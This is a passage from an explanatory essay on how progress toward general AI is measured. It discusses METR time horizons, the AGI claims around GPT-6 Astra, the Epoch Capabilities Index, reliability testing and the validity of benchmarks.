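An employer may not care about this distinction, since a good employee would notice the missing file and ask for it. But Naam's numbers then measure both how capable the AI is and how well companies' requests suit AI.

### Why forecasters like it

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Most benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so a trend line through them has to flatten even if models keep improving. A time horizon can grow from minutes to years on the same scale. It is also easier to understand, because readers can picture a week's work, while few know what another ten points on a benchmark would mean.

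Forecasts stated as time horizons are also useful because they can turn out to be clearly wrong. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year. If those arguments had been right, models might already have had 8-hour horizons. The models didn't, so he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster.

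Cotra's mistake was in the other direction. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November METR's estimate was around a working week. (The November tasks were different, so this isn't a perfectly clean test of her forecast.)

Equal steps on a scale may not be equally hard, even when the unit is familiar. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equally hard steps, so the shape of a line on a chart can't settle whether AI itself is improving exponentially. Unlike a thermometer, which shows how much hotter one day is than another, a benchmark only measures something related to capability.

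Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past the top of it two years later, so some of the fast growth in between may be a poor measure of how quickly models were improving.

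### Is there a horizon for general AI?

A time horizon of a month or a year, which people sometimes suggest would amount to general AI, is an arbitrary threshold. A family doctor sees a different patient every 15 minutes and a novelist may work on one book for five years, but neither job seems to need more general intelligence than the other.

Most people would score badly on this measure, as they would on the employment test. An accountant who has never written a program might have a 50% horizon of a few minutes, so a long software horizon can't be a requirement for general intelligence.

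Comparing AI with the professionals doesn't give a natural end point either. They also fail more often on longer tasks, so it might be fairer to look for the length at which a model's success rate drops below theirs, rather than below 50%. But if a model's success rate falls no faster with task length than people's does, the two curves may cross at an absurdly high number or never cross, as *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows. Claude got that number because the people in METR's data also struggled with the long tasks, not because it can do a project that would take a person 800,000 years.

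The same model can also have several horizons. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on a different set of tasks, without letting it write out its reasoning before answering. Its 50% horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, far longer than the team behind the tasks had predicted for 2028 but far shorter than the working week Astra can manage with its reasoning and tools.

A model with an 80% horizon of a year on private software tasks would be able to plan, track thousands of details and recover from its own mistakes over a very long project. This ability would be very valuable and hard to explain as memorization. The model might still be unable to book a flight on an unfamiliar website or judge which of two research ideas is worth a year of work.

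## What the measures share, where they disagree and what a high score shows

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He said of general AI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

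OpenAI's leaders didn't agree with one another either. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, chief executive Sam Altman had said a week earlier that the company hadn't quite reached AGI, but would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of the year. At about the same time, chief research officer Mark Chen said OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI. The scale behind the 80% is unclear.

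### The tests Astra had taken

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. The best evidence for Brockman and Huang's view was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved. OpenAI also reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer but has no set pass mark.

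The evidence on older proposals was thinner. AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Astra can't take the coffee test without a robot, and nobody has run Nilsson's employment test in full.

Days after the launch, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society points out that what several systems can do together isn't evidence of what any one of them can do.

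Huang's post drew a quick reply from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, who said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus prefers ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. An AI system would have to:

- follow the plot of a new film
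- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without made-up cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check
- write a Pulitzer-calibre book
- write an Oscar-calibre screenplay
- make a Nobel-calibre discovery

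When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks he and Brundage had set, according to a post in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. That seems harsh on at least two of them, since Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the proof-checking task and ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task. But Marcus and Brundage asked for an AI that could handle arbitrary proofs from the literature and almost any video game, and ARC-AGI-3's small grid puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games.

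*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. The pass mark supports this objection, because three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work and a system may miss only two. It therefore needs at least one Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel-calibre achievement to reach eight, and hardly any human would pass. Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then turned to the bet. But the bet came first, so he was returning to an earlier standard.

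### A contract that depended on the answer

For several years, billions of dollars depended on when general AI was judged to have arrived. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed $13 billion by 2023. In return it got, among other things, the right to sell products based on OpenAI's models. Huxiu reports that OpenAI insisted on an exception because it considered general AI too important for one company to own. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved general AI, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology.

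The contract didn't specify how anyone would know that general AI had been achieved. In 2023 the companies added a financial trigger, which a system would meet if it could earn profits of around $100 billion. Profit was easier to check, but it didn't measure generality. A narrow product could earn $100 billion if enough people needed it, and a general one could earn much less if competitors sold something similar. In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that a panel of independent experts verify any declaration by OpenAI's board.

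In April 2026 the companies replaced the triggers with dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not anyone declares AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman at Astra's launch whether he was formally announcing AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was more of a mission-level concept. Under the previous version of the contract, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, which would have had to choose a standard and defend it.

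### Eight measures side by side

A panel like that would have had plenty of standards to choose from, and they would have given it very different answers.

| Measure | What it counts | Weights | Human reference | Maximum | Latest reading | What full marks would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated brain regions | regions with a working model | usually equal, but depends on the map | the brain itself | 100% | near zero for people; partial models of a fruit fly | whether the regions work together |
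| Share of jobs and tasks | tasks AI can do, or that people use it for | equal, or by hours or wages | a worker's acceptable standard | 100% of the list | 49% of jobs have at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude (February 2026) | new jobs; whether one system can do them all |
| GDPval | work that judges rate as good as a professional's | equal for each task | professionals with 14 years' experience on average | 100% | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | choosing the task and finding the information |
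| Remote Labor Index | projects a client would accept | equal for each project | the freelancer who did the project | 100% | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | dealing with clients; work lasting months |
| Learning on the job (EBR-bench) | extra objectives completed after practice | equal for each objective | 13 players of varying experience | 21 objectives | 5 more after practice (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) | learning other work; improvement over years |
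| Ten cognitive abilities | points on tests of each ability | 10% each | a well-educated adult | 100% | 57% (GPT-5, October 2025) | abilities missing from the list |
| ARC-AGI-3 | levels finished and actions used | later levels count more | members of the public who finished the level | 100% | 81.2% with its own harness, 100% with reasoning preserved (December 2026) | long or open-ended work |
| METR's time horizon | length of task AI finishes half the time | set by a fitted curve | skilled professionals' time | none | about a working week (November 2026) | work outside software; higher reliability |

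None of the eight headline numbers includes cost, although cost was the first ambiguity Grace found in "human-level". The percentages also aren't comparable, because the reference groups are as different as people off the street playing an unfamiliar game and architects doing architecture.

In most of these tests, someone else has already decided what needs doing. GDPval, for example, gives no credit for asking clarifying questions. In a task OpenAI showed reporters, a user who was changing careers wanted a job-hunting website. Astra's predecessor worked for 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving into, as a good designer would.

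Running something for months also takes judgment that a finished project doesn't reveal. Huxiu describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the agent fell behind on the rent and granted staff leave too readily. This is weak evidence, since many human shopkeepers lose money too, but an agent could get full marks on most of the tests in the table and still run a shop badly.

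Some researchers' doubts about Astra concern qualities that the table barely covers. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than today's models do. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learns from fewer moves than people do, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes.

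Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI is already general because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition he checked, the claim held only under those based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychological tests, levels of capability or learning efficiency, and it could not be settled under the economic ones because nobody had good evidence on how much labour AI was replacing. He did all the scoring himself, and ARC-AGI-3 has since made the learning-efficiency case against the claim much stronger. But his main point, that these definitions measure different quantities and more test results won't merge them into one, still holds.

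He also asks who sets the threshold. A company that profits from announcing general AI could still propose a good test, but outsiders have reason to distrust it, just as they would a safety standard written by the company it regulates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The tests measure different quantities, but those quantities may rise together. If a single underlying ability drove all the scores, the choice of test would matter much less.

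The best-known attempt to extract one number from many tests is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index says it combines 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who adapted a technique that exam boards use to compare students who sat different exams. Their formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

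score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steeper benchmark therefore separates models of similar ability better, but it saturates sooner.

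Software estimates *C*, *D* and *α* by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose one model has taken only tests X and Y, and another only tests Y and Z. Because both took test Y, the method can compare them even on tests that only one of them took. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues connected 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores.

Epoch sets the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. It has to choose these values because the benchmark scores don't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. For example, adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would produce the same predictions. The index has no maximum, so it can keep rising as long as people keep making harder benchmarks.

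Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis disagrees and compares the index to IQ, where statisticians' assumptions determine the size of a point, so going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. I think he is right, because a different curve in the formula would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. No one has labelled any point on the scale general AI either.

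The index predicts results that didn't go into it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found an *R*² of 0.85. The median for the individual benchmarks they could check was 0.62. So two different methods, one based on test scores and the other on how long people take to do the tasks, put models in much the same order.

### Why the scores rise together

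Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Part of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing very old models with very new ones. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children between 2 and 16 only because both increase with age. Similarly, almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its correlations are high.

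Model size can play the same role as age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of many open models. The standard psychological method produced one dominant factor that looks like general intelligence but seems to have mostly reflected model size. When Kearns explicitly accounted for size in the statistics, this factor disappeared and more specific abilities emerged. These predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the abilities that an earlier method had extracted from benchmark scores alone.

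Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single capability score misses. One general dimension accounted for about half the variation in benchmark scores. Models that scored high on the second-largest dimension were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models hadn't automatically become as good at everything else.

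The article describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. It may be "deep", meaning that one underlying ability improves performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Or it may be "contingent", meaning that the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. In the same way, if a school hired a good tutor for every subject, marks would rise in all of them, even if learning French didn't help anyone with chemistry.

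Both explanations predict correlated scores, so we can't use the correlations to decide between them. But only the deep explanation predicts that newer models will also be better at tasks no developer has worked on. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably hadn't trained them on, and they program nearly as well in obscure languages as in popular ones. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are new, and Epoch still considered the question open in August 2026.

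Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish generality, because correlations show whether the same models rank highest, not whether any of them is good enough. Every model could be terrible at remembering last week's meeting while their ranking on that task matched their ranking on everything else. Even the two models at the top of Epoch's index in November fell short of Epoch's employee standard on all of Epoch's own tasks. The index can also only include abilities that somebody has turned into a benchmark.

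### Right once or right every time

A model that can do a task doesn't necessarily do it every time. METR's horizon for the same model is hours at 50% success but minutes at 80%, which shows how large the difference can be on long tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models do short, easy tasks.

The researchers wrote questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong and at least three of four people got it right. They also wrote variations on each question, changing names or layouts but keeping the logic. The final exam has 136 groups of four related questions, and each model attempted every question six times.

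The top five models' drop from 96–98% on a single try to an average of 86% comes from a strict rule. To pass a group, a model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. Here are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt at a question | 96.8% |
| At least one of four attempts at a question | 98.0% |
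| All four attempts at a question | 94.9% |
| All four attempts at all four questions in a group | 83.4% |

If Astra's mistakes were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only about 59% of the time (0.968^16). It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on certain questions.

Astra's score falls by about 2 points when the same question is asked four times, and by another 11 or 12 when all four related questions must be answered correctly. So inconsistency in the everyday sense explains only part of the drop. A model that always answers three of a group's questions correctly and always gets the fourth wrong is perfectly consistent, but it scores zero for that group. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

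If the model sometimes slips, the user can ask several times and take the most common answer. If it always miscounts overlapping keys on a ring, asking again won't help, but the user can learn not to rely on it to count them. More reasoning time also helps with some kinds of question more than others. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score for answering every question in a group correctly fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 points on visual ones.

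People got 90.8% of these questions right on a single try, 6 points below Astra, even after the researchers had thrown out the questions that people found hardest. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people repeatedly. If people's mistakes were independent, people would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The real figure is probably a lot higher, but without it we can't say whether Astra's 83.4% is below the human rate.

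People and models differ more clearly in the kinds of mistakes they make. Of all the questions the researchers tried, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models had some of their lowest scores on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. Across question types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. The single scale of difficulty that an index needs may therefore work reasonably well for comparing models with each other but badly for comparing them with people.

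### Are the benchmarks valid?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark designers give evidence of construct validity. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 32% compared models with people. 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so in most papers a reader couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, before most of the tests in the table above.

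Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test can mislead without containing any mistakes. AIME is an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model could get every problem right and still fail at the same kind of problem with awkward numbers, in which case its AIME score would be accurate but would overstate its ability in mathematics.

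They also recommend measuring only the ability in question, which is hard to do with several of the tests in the table. Low scores need as much checking as high ones, because a low score on EBR-bench may come from bad notes rather than an inability to learn the game, and early scores on ARC-AGI-3 may have partly reflected trouble reading the grid.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Their influence was clear in 2012, when a neural network's large win on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks.

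In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring how good any of them is. A ranking is enough for a researcher who wants to know which method works better, but a measure of progress toward general AI also has to show how close models are to it.

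Rankings can fail too, if some developers prepare their models for a test more than others. In 2024 Hardt and two colleagues compared older and newer language models on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The newer ones scored higher for the same amount of computing power. The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training on similar questions, and most of the newer models' advantage disappeared. The newer models had apparently just been trained more on that kind of question, which can happen without anyone cheating or leaking answers.

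A test becomes less informative as more people train for it. A short coding test might predict who will be a good programmer, because people who pass have usually learned many other skills. Once applicants spend months practising only for that test, more of them pass without those skills, and the employer learns less from a pass. The same can happen with AI tests, because a developer can generate millions of practice questions.

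When many benchmarks are combined, errors from flaws in individual ones, such as wrong answers or odd wording, tend to cancel out. But combining them doesn't help if developers train for all 41 benchmarks, because that raises every score. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overestimate some models for this reason.

The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, argue that average scores suited an earlier kind of AI. If a program only reads postcodes, its accuracy on a sample of postcodes is a good guide to how it will do at the post office. But people use general-purpose models for tasks that look nothing like the test. The team proposes rating how much each question demands of abilities such as reasoning or background knowledge, then working out how demanding a question a model can handle. These ratings can be used to predict how the model will do on new tasks, and others can check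 the predictions.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI. He said there will probably "never be a single test" for AGI because of the "general" in its name.

### Does the finishing line matter?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, think it is a mistake to search for a threshold that marks the arrival of general AI. They argue that if general AI were as momentous as people say, its arrival should be as obvious as the explosion of the first atomic bomb. They don't expect any level of capability to produce sudden effects, so they think a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on.

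Their reason is that powerful technologies spread slowly, in stages. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, somebody creates a better language model, somebody else turns it into a legal research tool, and then law firms have to be persuaded to use it. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage, the creation of a better model.

The events of September 2026 fit this view fairly well. Brockman and Huang made their announcements, and experts argued about them. By then, the contract that would once have given such an announcement real consequences no longer depended on one.

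But slow effects don't make an invention unimportant. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and historians still consider the motor a milestone. The argument is also weaker when the people building a technology are its first users. AI companies don't have to persuade anyone before using a new model in their own research, and Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If a model could do nearly all of that work, the effects might come much faster than with electric motors.

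Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, argues instead that a vague destination can still have a direction, although the direction becomes less clear as you get closer. Someone driving from Lisbon to "Eastern Europe" knows to head east and doesn't need to decide where Eastern Europe begins until around Vienna.

The measures support him on both counts. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at almost everything anyone tested, so people who define general AI quite differently could agree that GPT-5 was closer to it. The leading models of late 2026 are harder to rank. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's real work, but got whole groups of questions right only 74% of the time on Humanity's First Exam, compared with 92% for Astra. Which model is closer depends on whether general AI mainly means doing difficult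 work or not failing at easy things.

Kapoor and Narayanan's advice is therefore more useful now than it would have been in 2020, when "more general" was a good enough description of where AI was going. A hospital that wants to use a model to read scans needs to know how often the model misses a tumour. A government worried about AI speeding up AI development needs to know how much of the research AI can do without people. Both can set a threshold for the ability they care about without deciding whether the model is AGI.
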